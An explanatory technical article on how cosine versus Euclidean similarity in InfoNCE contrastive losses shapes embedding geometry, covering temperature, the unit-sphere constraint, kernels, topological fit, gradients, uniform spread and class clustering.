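# Cosine and Euclidean similarity in contrastive embeddings, and the shapes each produces

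## What does the similarity function do in a contrastive loss?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called the encoder, to turn inputs into vectors so that related inputs end up close together and unrelated ones end up apart. An input's vector is called its embedding, a word also used for the whole set of vectors. Researchers train encoders this way on photographs, photographs paired with captions, recordings from animal brains, and the internal activity of language models. In each case, they must define "close" by choosing a similarity function, a formula that takes two vectors and returns one number, higher for closer pairs. Cosine similarity, the common default, depends only on the directions of the two vectors. The main alternative, Euclidean similarity, uses the straight-line distance between them, so it also depends on their lengths.

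Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, applied the technique to language models working through reasoning problems. They split a model's written reasoning into sentences and recorded the model's activation, the long list of numbers in one layer of the network, at the end of each sentence. An encoder then mapped each activation to a much shorter vector. For any sentence used as the anchor, the positive (the input that training treats as related) is a neighbouring sentence from the same solution. The negatives are sentences from a distant part of that solution or from solutions to other problems. Nobody labels the sentences by hand, and the encoder is trained only to group successive activations together and separate distant ones.

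The loss function that turns this instruction into a number is InfoNCE. It poses a multiple-choice question: given the anchor, which of the candidates is the positive? Write z for the anchor's embedding, z⁺ for the positive's, z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on for the negatives', s for the similarity function and τ for the temperature, a positive number that divides every similarity. Then

L = −log ( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(z, zᵢ⁻)/τ) ) )

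The exponentials give every candidate a weight above zero, and the fraction (the softmax) is the positive's share of the total weight. The loss is minus the logarithm of that share, so it approaches zero as the share approaches 100%. The loss comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), and its original use was close to the example above. According to *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2022), it tied the embedding of the present to the embedding of a later moment.

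The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If the anchor has similarity 0.9 to its positive and 0.5 to a single negative, then at τ = 1 the positive holds about 60% of the weight and the loss is 0.51. At τ = 0.1 the positive holds 98% of the weight and the loss is 0.018, leaving little to correct. With many negatives, a low temperature also concentrates the correction on the few most similar to the anchor. The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity is that negative's share of the weight divided by τ, and at low temperature those few hold nearly all of the negatives' weight.

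The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, because adding the same constant to every similarity multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The comparison between cosine and Euclidean similarity relies on this property.

The formula also does not specify the similarity function s. In *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced CEBRA, a contrastive method for brain recordings on which Harrasse and colleagues based their encoder. They explicitly treat the similarity function as replaceable, provided that more similar pairs score higher and the scores have an upper bound. They used cosine similarity in most of their analyses and offer negative squared distance as the other main option. They add that the choice shapes the embedding space and encodes assumptions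 about how positives and negatives arise. A similarity swap is retraining the same encoder on the same pairs with the other function.

### Four ways to score a pair

Let u·v be the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and ‖u‖ the length, or norm, of u. Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Negative distance is −‖u − v‖ and negative squared distance is −‖u − v‖². Both have a maximum of 0, when the points coincide, and no minimum. The unnormalised dot product is u·v itself, which equals ‖u‖‖v‖ times the cosine similarity.

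In practice, "Euclidean" can refer to either the distance or the squared distance. The blog post *Learning Embedding Spaces with Metrics via Contrastive Learning* defines it without the square, while Schneider and colleagues define it with the square. The two produce different losses, so it helps to check which one an author means.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree about which of two candidates is closer to an anchor. Suppose the anchor is (1,0) and the candidates are (3,0) and (0,1). The first candidate lies in the same direction as the anchor but three times as far from the origin, so its cosine similarity to the anchor is 1, the highest possible value, and its squared distance is 4. The second has the same length as the anchor but lies at a right angle to it, so its cosine similarity is 0 and its squared distance is 2.

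| Similarity | Formula | (1,0) with (3,0) | (1,0) with (0,1) | Share of weight on (3,0) at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Negative distance | −‖u − v‖ | −2 | −1.41 | 36% |
| Negative squared distance | −‖u − v‖² | −4 | −2 | 12% |
| Unnormalised dot product | u·v | 3 | 0 | 95% |

So the functions differ in which candidate they rank as nearer. If (3,0) is the positive, the pair already has the maximum cosine similarity, so moving either point can't raise its score. Under either distance, the encoder still has to close a gap of two units.

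Lengthening a vector that already points the right way always raises its dot product, so the dot product has no upper bound and fails the second CEBRA requirement. It is still widely used for text retrieval and recommendation (Feng and Watanabe, 2026, *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*). It differs from Euclidean similarity, although both depend on length, because a long vector in the right direction scores well under the dot product and badly under Euclidean distance.

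### The same formula on the unit sphere

The disagreement in the table looks like a disagreement between formulas. Most of it disappears once every vector has length one. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v

If both norms are 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product is the cosine, so

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings of length one equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so it is 0 for identical directions, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) averages this identity over positive pairs to translate an older distance-based measure of how well positives line up into cosines. It also reports that scaling embeddings to length one is common practice, partly because it simplifies the mathematics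 and partly because it has improved performance in experiments.

For unit vectors, the negative squared distance divided by 2τ equals the cosine divided by τ, minus the constant 1/τ, which cancels in InfoNCE. An encoder with unit-length outputs therefore has the same loss and gradients under cosine similarity at temperature 0.1 as under negative squared distance at temperature 0.2. Someone who switches from cosine to negative squared distance without changing the temperature setting has in effect halved the temperature, and might mistake the result for an effect of the geometry.

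For vectors of any length, the squared distance splits into two parts:

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos(u, v))

Squared Euclidean distance is the sum of two parts, a penalty for unequal lengths and the angular difference scaled by the lengths. For (1,0) and (3,0), the second part is zero, so the whole squared distance of 4 comes from the first. Fixing all lengths at one removes the first part and makes the scaling factor in the second constant. The difference between cosine similarity and negative squared distance therefore comes mainly from the length constraint and very little from the formula.

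Some encoders scale their output vectors to length one. Others output vectors of any length, and the similarity function does the scaling. In the second case, the loss still doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Stretching a vector u leaves its cosine with every other vector unchanged, so the gradient with respect to u has no component along u. Feng and Watanabe checked this on text-retrieval models by computing the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the training objective is to each component of an embedding. Under cosine similarity, the sensitivity to length was about 10⁻²⁰, effectively zero. Under the dot product, it was about 10⁻³·⁵ for the document vectors of a retrieval model called Contriever.

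### Constraint and kernel

Changing the similarity function can also change the kernel, which gives each candidate's weight as a function of its distance d from the anchor. This weight is the exponentiated similarity in the softmax. Negative squared distance gives a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/τ). By the identity above, cosine similarity also gives a Gaussian, with d as the straight-line distance through the sphere. Negative distance without the square gives exp(−d/τ), which falls off more slowly. The Cauchy kernel, 1/(1 + d²), falls off even more slowly at long range. It can take the same place in the loss, although it is not the exponential of a negative distance.

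The faster the kernel falls with distance, the less a faraway point contributes to the loss. At τ = 1, the Gaussian kernel gives a candidate one unit from the anchor about 3,000 times the weight of a candidate three units away, so the farther one practically drops out of the loss. The ratio is about 7 for the unsquared distance and 5 for the Cauchy kernel, so a distant negative still repels the anchor in both cases.

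The constraint and the kernel can vary separately. Replacing cosine similarity with negative squared distance and doubling the temperature removes the unit-sphere constraint but keeps the kernel. Replacing it with unsquared distance between vectors of any length changes both. Using unsquared distance between unit vectors, an option mentioned in the blog post on embedding spaces, keeps the constraint and changes only the kernel. This distance is the square root of 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the candidates keep the same order as under cosine similarity and only their weights differ.

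Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Your Contrastive Learning Is Secretly Doing Stochastic Neighbor Embedding*, made both changes to SimCLR, an image method that treats two altered copies of one picture as a positive pair and compares them by cosine similarity. They showed that SimCLR's loss is a special case of stochastic neighbour embedding, an older technique for drawing maps of data, which is where the vocabulary of kernels comes from. In a simulation with five clusters of points in a plane, they removed the scaling to length one and replaced the cosine with negative distance. Their later variant, t-SimCLR, also replaces the Gaussian kernel with a Student t-distribution, the heavy-tailed family to which the Cauchy belongs. Its denominator also adds up the weights of all pairs in the batch instead of those of one anchor's candidates. Because of these additional differences, a better result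 for t-SimCLR than for SimCLR would not by itself establish that leaving the sphere was the reason.

### Why people look at the shape

The shape of an embedding matters in work on activations because the embedding is often the object of study, whereas many other uses of contrastive learning need only an accurate system built on top of it. A language model's activations form a trajectory, with one point per token or sentence, in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that these trajectories collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces during reasoning. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which covers about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps across eight models, also finds much of the variation in a smaller subspace, and says that modelling the full space is often impractical.

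Harrasse and colleagues describe reasoning as switching among a few regimes, each with its own linear rule for getting from one step to the next. In d dimensions, each regime has d² + d + d(d+1)/2 adjustable numbers, for the rule, its offset and the spread of the noise. That is 18 numbers in three dimensions and about 6.3 million in 2,048, far too many to estimate from 40,000 observed steps. A small embedding makes the fit possible and lets people see the path. Harrasse and colleagues' plots use embeddings trained with a loss that compares only directions. In these plots, the paths of ordinary models tend to stay in one region or switch back and forth between neighbouring ones, while those of models fine-tuned for reasoning more often pass through separate clusters in order.

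The same motive applies to embeddings trained without a contrastive loss. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compressed activations to 128 dimensions with a loss that rewards predicting the next state. The resulting clusters matched recognisable phases of a solution, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking candidate answers.

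Statements about such maps can concern geometry or topology. Geometry covers distances, angles and curvature, such as how far apart two clusters are or how sharply a path bends. Topology covers what stays the same when a shape is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing, namely the numbers of separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows (known as Betti numbers). A circle, an ellipse and the outline of a square have different geometry but the same topology. A circle and a line segment differ in topology because no stretching closes the segment into a loop. Although topology is coarser than geometry, the choice of similarity function can still affect topological findings, because scaling vectors to length one can glue points together. For example, two circles of different sizes around the origin are separate pieces before scaling and a single piece afterward.

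## Where can the points go under each choice?

An encoder with d outputs produces vectors with d coordinates. Cosine similarity ignores their lengths, so the embedding effectively lies on the unit sphere of dimension d − 1. This is a circle with two outputs and the surface of a ball with three. With Euclidean similarity, whether or not the distance is squared, the points can go anywhere in d-dimensional space.

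The sphere is finite and closed. A point that moves straight ahead returns to its start without meeting an edge, and no two points are more than 2 apart in a straight line. No point on the sphere is more central than any other, because the centre is the origin, which isn't on the surface. Flat space has no edge either, but it is infinite, and any finite cloud of points in it has a middle and a rim. Authors sometimes confuse the two. Chou and Alam (2024), in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, point out that an earlier team called CLIP's space Euclidean. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, scales its embeddings to length one, which puts them on a sphere.

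### How the spaces nest

Flat space of d − 1 dimensions fits inside the sphere that d cosine outputs provide, and that sphere fits inside flat space of d dimensions. The second half of this is immediate, because the unit sphere is a set of points in d-dimensional space. The first half relies on stereographic projection, a construction that mapmakers also use. Picture a globe with a flat plane running through its equator, and draw a straight line from the north pole through any point of the plane. The line meets the globe at exactly one other point. This pairs every point of the plane with its own point on the globe, leaves out only the pole, and keeps neighbours together. In coordinates, a point x of the plane goes to

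( 2x, ‖x‖² − 1 ) / ( ‖x‖² + 1 )

and the same formula works in any number of dimensions.

Switching from Euclidean to cosine similarity therefore loses at most one dimension, and one extra output makes up for it. If an arrangement leaves any point of the sphere uncovered, the same construction can use that point as the pole and flatten the arrangement into d − 1 dimensions. Only an arrangement that covers the whole sphere can't be flattened. So d cosine outputs can hold every shape that d − 1 Euclidean outputs can hold, plus the complete sphere.

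In *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025) trained several autoencoders on 400,000 points from the surface of an ordinary sphere. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. The network that compressed each point to two free numbers failed to reconstruct part of the sphere, while the networks that used three free numbers or three numbers scaled to length one could fit all of it. The two-number network's errors were concentrated around a single point, as one would expect if the plane can hold every point of the sphere except the pole.

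### Which shapes fit

A shape fits a space if it can be placed there without overlapping or tearing, so that different points get different places and neighbours stay neighbours. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (Van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, a one-to-one matching that is continuous in both directions, known as a homeomorphism.

| Shape | Cosine, 2 outputs | Euclidean, 2 outputs | Cosine, 3 outputs | Euclidean, 3 outputs | Cosine, 4 outputs | Euclidean, 4 outputs |
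|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ring | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Disc | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sphere surface | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Torus | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Because of the nesting, no row changes from "yes" to "no" from left to right. Two cosine outputs can hold a ring, but the ring fills the circle and leaves no room for a second ring or even a separate point. They can't hold a disc, which is why Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022), in *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning*, dropped cosine similarity to make flat maps of image collections.

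A torus is the surface of a doughnut. It arises when data vary in two independent cyclic ways, as the angles of two robot joints do. It fits in three Euclidean outputs as an ordinary doughnut. With three cosine outputs, it would have to lie on the surface of a ball. If it left a gap there, it would flatten into the plane, which can't hold a closed surface. If it left no gap, it would be a sphere, which it isn't. Four cosine outputs are enough. For two angles a and b, the point

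(cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b) / √2

always has length one, and different pairs of angles give different points.

The "no" entries are firm, because a network's output changes continuously with its input. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, for example, any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same spot. An apparent tear in a plot of unscaled outputs is usually a short piece of the data that the network has stretched across a wide gap. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) compressed 1,000 points on a circle to one number each and got a break that spanned several neighbouring points. The break persisted when they changed the network's width, depth, activation function and training algorithm.

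The "yes" entries are weaker because they mean only that a placement exists, and training may not find it. When Batson and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress a torus from four dimensions to three, a few produced the doughnut shape, but more often they pinched one of the torus's circles in two places. A contrastive encoder has even less pressure to find a faithful placement, because InfoNCE penalises only merging an anchor with its negatives, while an autoencoder loses accuracy whenever it merges two different inputs.

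Cosine similarity also allows a real tear at the origin, where scaling to length one is undefined. Two vectors just on either side of the origin end up at opposite points of the sphere. Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae (2025) warn of these jumps in *Keep your distance*, which is about spreading points over spheres. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained a type of autoencoder on pictures of an L-shaped block at every angle of rotation, so the correct embedding is a ring. The encoder produced two numbers and scaled the pair to length one. In two of the three runs they display, the unscaled outputs traced a figure eight that crossed itself near the origin, and scaling broke the ring apart there.

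In the simplest case, the result is two separate arcs on opposite sides of the circle. Esmaeili and colleagues proved that smooth training can't repair this split without merging inputs at some point, because it can't change the order of the arcs' four endpoints around the circle. Real training can avoid this limit only because it jumps from one step to the next. Their loss wasn't contrastive, but their scaling step is the same one cosine similarity applies. Two arcs in a cosine embedding are therefore weak evidence that the data come in two pieces, so it is worth plotting the unscaled vectors too.

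### Fit and distance

A shape can fit perfectly and still have badly distorted distances. Under stereographic projection, points x and y of the plane land on the sphere at a straight-line distance of

2‖x − y‖ / √( (1 + ‖x‖²)(1 + ‖y‖²) )

On a line through the plane's origin, the points at positions 0 and 1 land 1.41 apart on the sphere, while those at 10 and 11 land 0.018 apart, although both pairs are one unit apart in the plane. Points far from the origin crowd together around the pole. An encoder can reduce this distortion by using only a small patch of the sphere, since a small patch is nearly flat. But all cosines within the patch are then close to 1, so the softmax can separate the points only at a very low temperature.

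The torus is the reverse case, in which the sphere preserves distances better. On a doughnut whose tube has radius 1 and whose central ring has radius 3, the outer rim is twice as long as the inner one, so the same turn of a robot joint covers twice the distance on the outside. No smooth placement in three dimensions avoids such unevenness. On the four-output torus above, a given turn of either joint covers the same distance wherever it starts. This torus lies entirely on the unit sphere, so four cosine outputs can represent it as evenly as four Euclidean outputs, and more evenly than three Euclidean outputs.

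### Changes that leave the loss alone

Rotating the whole embedding about the origin preserves all lengths, angles and distances, so it leaves both the cosine and Euclidean losses unchanged. A single coordinate therefore has no meaning by itself, and two training runs can produce the same arrangement in different orientations.

Shifting all the points by the same vector leaves Euclidean losses unchanged but changes cosine losses. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) have cosine similarity 0 and are 1.41 apart. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11,10) and (10,11), which are still 1.41 apart but have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Cosine similarity therefore depends on where the origin is, while Euclidean similarity does not. This matters when interpreting norms, because they are distances from the origin.

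Lengthening or shortening a single vector leaves the cosine loss unchanged but changes the Euclidean loss, because the point's distance to nearly every other point changes.

Scaling the whole embedding by a factor c has no effect under cosine similarity. Under negative squared distance it is the same as dividing the temperature by c², and under negative unsquared distance it is the same as dividing it by c. A Euclidean encoder can therefore set its own effective temperature. Chou and Alam let their models learn a multiplier on the similarities, equal to one over the temperature, and capped it at 100 for both cosine and unsquared distance. The cap limits how sharp the comparison can get under cosine, but with distances the encoder can get around it by producing longer vectors.

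### A floor under the cosine loss

A small example shows what this freedom does to the loss. Put three anchors at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each in exactly the same place as its own positive. Each anchor has the other two corners as negatives, and the temperature is 1. With negative squared distance and sides of length a, the loss is

L = ln(1 + 2e^(−a²))

With squared distance, the loss is 0.551 when the triangle has side 1 and 0.036 when it has side 2, and it tends to zero as the triangle grows, even though the shape stays the same. With unsquared distance, the loss is also 0.551 at side 1 but falls more slowly, to 0.240 at side 2. Enlarging the triangle lowers the loss because every positive is already closer to its anchor than the negatives are. If a negative is closer than the positive, enlarging the embedding raises that anchor's loss.

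With cosine similarity and the triangle centred on the origin, the corners are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is −0.5 and the loss is ln(1 + 2e^(−1.5)), or 0.369. The loss is the same at any radius, and no other arrangement of the three points gives a lower one. Negative squared distance behaves differently even when the temperatures are matched. At temperature 2, it also gives 0.369 for corners on the unit circle, but the loss still falls towards zero as the triangle grows.

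Because cosines stay between −1 and 1, the negatives always keep some of the softmax weight, so no encoder can bring the cosine loss below some value above zero. Researchers in face recognition ran into the same limit. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey of that field, reports that when they scaled both the image vectors and the class vectors to length one, the softmax loss stayed very high on the training data. They fixed this by scaling the image vectors to a larger fixed radius, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

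Böhm and colleagues calculated a floor for SimCLR with batches of 1,024 images at temperature 0.5. Two altered copies of each image make 2,048 embeddings, so every anchor has one positive and 2,046 negatives. With the positive at similarity 1 and all the negatives at −1, the loss is

ln(1 + 2046 e^(−4)) ≈ 3.65

This is a valid bound, but no encoder can reach it. If all of one anchor's negatives sat at the opposite pole, they would sit on top of each other, and most of them are negatives for each other too. The best possible average follows from the fact that a squared length is never negative. For n unit vectors,

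0 ≤ ‖u₁ + … + uₙ‖² = n + (the sum of the n(n − 1) cosines between different vectors)

so the average cosine between different vectors is at least −1/(n − 1). *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) applies this bound to embeddings of emotion categories. For three vectors it gives −0.5, which is the triangle above. For 1,024 it gives about −0.001, so on average the vectors can't get much further apart than perpendicular.

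Lee and colleagues proved that the lowest loss occurs when every positive has cosine 1 and every negative exactly −1/(n − 1), and their theorem covers SimCLR's loss. For 1,024 images at temperature 0.5, that gives

ln(1 + 2046 e^(−2(1 + 1/1023))) ≈ 5.63

Reaching this loss value takes at least 1,023 outputs, and SimCLR typically has 128. Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* that many practical settings have too few outputs for the ideal arrangement. They left the best alternative as an open problem outside one special case. Having only 128 outputs makes little difference to the loss here. Points scattered at random over the sphere would already average about 5.64, as long as each positive coincided with its anchor. Three outputs leave much less room, so even evenly spread points only get the loss down to about 6.22.

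Böhm and colleagues' SimCLR encoder with 128 outputs finished at a loss of 5.8, less than 0.2 above the tighter bound of 5.63. Measured against the looser bound of 3.65, it would appear to have more than two units of room for improvement. Their cosine encoder with three outputs finished at 6.3, and the smaller sphere alone can account for the higher loss.

Böhm and colleagues got a loss of 2.3 with 128 outputs and a Euclidean loss based on the Cauchy kernel. Because that loss can approach zero, a value below the cosine encoder's 5.8 is not evidence that the Euclidean encoder is better. They warn against comparing the two values, and judged their embeddings mainly by how well an image's nearest neighbours predict its class. Two cosine losses can be just as hard to compare if their temperatures differ. For 1,024 images, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the minimum possible loss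 from 5.63 to about 0.09, given enough outputs.

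## Do the points cluster, spread evenly or drift apart?

Comparing loss values can't settle how an embedding arranges its points. The gradient is more useful here, because it gives the direction in which each training step moves a point. Take an anchor z and its candidates c₁, c₂ and so on, one of which is the positive z⁺, and let pₖ be candidate k's share of the softmax weight. Under negative squared distance, InfoNCE is

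L = ‖z − z⁺‖²/τ + log Σₖ exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²/τ)

Differentiating the first term with respect to z gives 2(z − z⁺)/τ, and differentiating the second gives −Σₖ pₖ · 2(z − cₖ)/τ. The shares add up to one, so z cancels and leaves

∇L = (2/τ)(m − z⁺), where m = Σₖ pₖcₖ

Here m is the average position of the candidates, weighted by their shares. Training moves the anchor against the gradient, in the direction from m to the positive rather than from the anchor to the positive. Even an anchor that already sits on its positive therefore keeps moving away from the negatives. The step shrinks as the positive's share approaches 100%, because m then approaches z⁺.

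For cosine similarity, write ẑ for z scaled to length one, and m̂ for the weighted mean of the scaled candidates. Then

∇L = (m̂ − ẑ⁺)⊥ / (τ‖z‖)

where ⊥ means dropping the part that points along z, which has no effect on any cosine. The division by ‖z‖ appears because a longer vector has to move further to turn by the same angle. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, derive this gradient for a temperature of one.

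Suppose the anchor is (1, 0), the positive is (0.6, 0.8) and the only negative is (0.8, −0.6). All three have length one, so cosine similarity at temperature 1 and negative squared distance at temperature 2 give the same shares, 45% to the positive and 55% to the negative. Under squared distance, the anchor's step is (−0.11, 0.77), mostly sideways towards the positive and slightly inwards towards the origin. Under cosine, it is (0, 0.77), the same step without the inward part. An anchor at (2, 0) would take a cosine step half as long and turn by about a quarter of the angle. A sideways step lengthens the vector slightly, so norms grow during cosine training.

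The two measures also differ in how strongly they pull a point towards a distant positive. Under squared Euclidean distance, the pull grows in proportion to the distance. Under cosine similarity, it is proportional to the sine of the angle, so it is strongest at 90 degrees and vanishes when the two vectors point in opposite directions. This weakening rarely matters for long, because few positive pairs stay more than 90 degrees apart. Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers (2024), in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*, trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The share of positive pairs more than 90 degrees apart fell from 11% in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) to 1% by the sixteenth.

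### Even spread on the sphere

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out where these steps lead if the number of negatives M grows without limit. Let f(x) be the unit-length embedding of an input x, y its positive, x⁻ a random input, and E an average over the data. The cosine loss minus log M approaches

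−(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(y) ] + E[ log E exp( f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ ) ]

The left-hand term measures alignment and is lowest when every positive pair coincides, while the right-hand term measures uniformity and is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. The gap between the actual loss and this limit shrinks like 1/√M.

The result describes the best possible encoder, which training may not find. It also requires that a perfectly uniform encoder exists, and sometimes none does. For example, data that vary in only one way trace a curve, and a smooth curve can't cover a sphere. With a finite set of training images, perfect alignment and perfect uniformity are impossible together, because perfect alignment puts all the altered copies of an image at one point and finitely many points can't cover a sphere. The realistic outcome is a finite set of points with fairly even gaps.

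Wang and Isola tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using two outputs, a temperature of 0.5 and 256 negatives. The contrastive encoder spread the images around the circle more evenly than the same network did when trained on class labels or left untrained.

The exponential in the loss is essential to spread points evenly. Minimising the average cosine alone would allow any arrangement whose vectors add up to zero. That includes four points at the corners of a square, but also two points at each of two opposite poles, which Tokarchuk and colleagues use as an example of poor spread. The exponential penalises the overlaps, and the temperature τ determines by how much. Summed over the six pairs, exp(cosine/τ) is only 0.3% higher for the poles than for the square at τ = 10, 46% higher at τ = 1, and about 11,000 times as high at τ = 0.1. As the temperature approaches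 zero, only the closest pair matters, and the task becomes the Tammes problem of maximising the smallest gap between points on a sphere.

### What stops the drift in flat space

Unbounded space has no uniform distribution. Spreading a total probability of one evenly over an infinite area leaves a density of zero everywhere. The repulsive term of the loss has no minimum there either. For a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in d dimensions, the squared-distance version of that term is

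−(d/2) ln(1 + 2σ²/τ) − dσ²/(τ + 2σ²)

It keeps falling as the cloud widens. Once σ is large, each doubling lowers it by d ln 2, or 1.39 for two outputs.

In practice, training ends before the points move very far apart, because the steps shrink as the points separate. In the equilateral triangle from the previous section, with every anchor on its positive and τ = 1, enlarging the sides from 2 to 3 makes an anchor's step about 95 times smaller with the Gaussian kernel (squared distance), but only 2.3 times smaller with the Cauchy kernel. A Gaussian-kernel embedding nearly stops expanding once its points are well apart, while a Cauchy embedding continues to expand. Böhm and colleagues trained an encoder with two outputs and the Cauchy kernel for 1,000 epochs and reached a loss of 3.7. After 5,000 epochs the loss was 2.9, still far above the minimum of zero.

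Weight decay also limits the drift by shrinking the network's weights slightly at every step, which tends to shrink the embeddings. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Draganov and colleagues, SimCLR embeddings had an average norm of 16.4 without weight decay and 0.41 with a decay setting of 0.0005. A Euclidean loss counteracts this shrinkage but a cosine loss doesn't, so these norms don't predict the norms of embeddings trained with a Euclidean loss.

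Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, solved a related case exactly, for a classifier that scores images by dot products. Without a penalty, longer class vectors always lower the loss, but a penalty on their squared length makes the best length finite. For three classes and image vectors of length one, their equation gives a best length of about 2.1 at a penalty strength of 0.01, and only about 3.3 at 0.001.

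Overlapping positives can stop the drift even without a penalty. Suppose the embedding has two spots a distance a apart. Each comparison has an anchor at one spot and one candidate at each spot. Usually the positive is the candidate at the anchor's own spot, but in a fraction q of comparisons it is the one at the other spot. The average squared-distance loss is

ln(1 + e^(−a²/τ)) + q a²/τ

and for q below one half it is lowest at

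a² = τ ln( (1 − q)/q )

At τ = 1, the best distance between the two spots is 2.14 for an overlap of 1% and 1.48 for 10%. The spots merge when the overlap reaches 50% and keep moving apart indefinitely when there is none.

Cosine similarity at the matching temperature of 0.5 gives the same distance of 1.48 for an overlap of 10%, or an angle of 96 degrees. Keeping the points on the sphere changes the best distance only when the overlap is below 1.8%, because that distance would then exceed the sphere's diameter of 2. In this simple case, the two similarities therefore give different distances only for unrelated inputs.

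In flat space, changing the temperature only rescales the best arrangement, as the previous section showed. On the sphere, the radius is fixed, so changing the temperature changes the angles instead. With 10% overlap, lowering the cosine temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the best angle from 96 to 39 degrees, while inputs without any overlap still go to opposite poles. A lower temperature therefore groups related inputs more tightly relative to the size of the sphere.

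### When clusters form

Training with labels is the most direct way to produce clusters. Supervised contrastive learning treats all inputs with the same label as positives for one another. Graf and colleagues proved that its cosine loss is lowest when each class shrinks to a single point and the class points form a regular simplex, with every pair equally far apart. Two classes sit at opposite poles, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. With K classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), the bound from the previous section, so ten classes sit about 96 degrees apart. The proof assumes equally large classes, an encoder flexible enough to put any input anywhere, and at least K − 1 output dimensions.

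*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that complete collapse erases differences within a class that later tasks may need. An encoder trained to map every image of a dog to the same point would lose the differences between breeds.

Without labels, the ideal arrangement has no clusters, because the SimCLR loss is lowest when every image sits at its own corner of a simplex. In the earlier example with 1,024 images at temperature 0.5, that minimum was 5.63. Collapsing the images into ten classes of equal size raises the loss to 6.00, because about a tenth of the negatives then coincide with the anchor. With 100 classes, the loss is 5.66, close to the minimum.

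This small difference fits the argument of *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025). The paper relates the unlabelled loss to a supervised one that leaves out negatives from the anchor's own class, and proves that the supervised loss is lowest when each class collapses to a single point and these points form a simplex. When there are many classes, an anchor has few negatives from its own class, so leaving them out changes the loss little. But two losses can be close in value and still have very different minima, as the 5.63 and 5.66 above illustrate, so something else must favour clusters. Overlapping positives can favour them, for example when close crops of two different cats look almost the same. The network can too, since a smooth function gives similar inputs similar outputs.

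How the data is divided into batches also affects the spread. Lee and colleagues show that if the batches never change, negatives in the same batch end up further apart than negatives in different batches. With four images in two fixed batches of two, the two images in each batch go to opposite poles, but an image from one batch can land on the same point as an image from the other. Reshuffling the batches can put those two images in the same batch, where they are compared.

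### More classes than the outputs can separate equally

A regular simplex of K classes needs K − 1 output dimensions, so a circle has room for only three equally distant classes. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied the case of more classes than a simplex can fit. They analysed a classifier whose image and class vectors all have length one, in the limit as the temperature approaches zero. The best arrangement then maximises the smallest distance between any class vector and the region spanned by all the others. On a circle, this spaces the classes evenly, however many there are.

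Ten classes on a circle therefore sit 36 degrees apart. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.81 and a straight-line distance of 0.62, whereas any two classes in the ten-class simplex in nine dimensions have a cosine of −0.11 and a distance of 1.49. Any ten classes of equal size would be spaced this evenly, so the spacing doesn't show how the classes are related.

The order of the classes around the circle can reflect which ones are similar. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two outputs on cars, trucks, cats and dogs, and in all five runs it placed cats next to dogs. When they fixed the class vectors so that cats and dogs were opposite each other, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements with cats next to dogs.

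They also tested 100 classes with ten outputs. The trained network approached the predicted arrangement only at fairly low temperatures, which also gave the best test accuracy.

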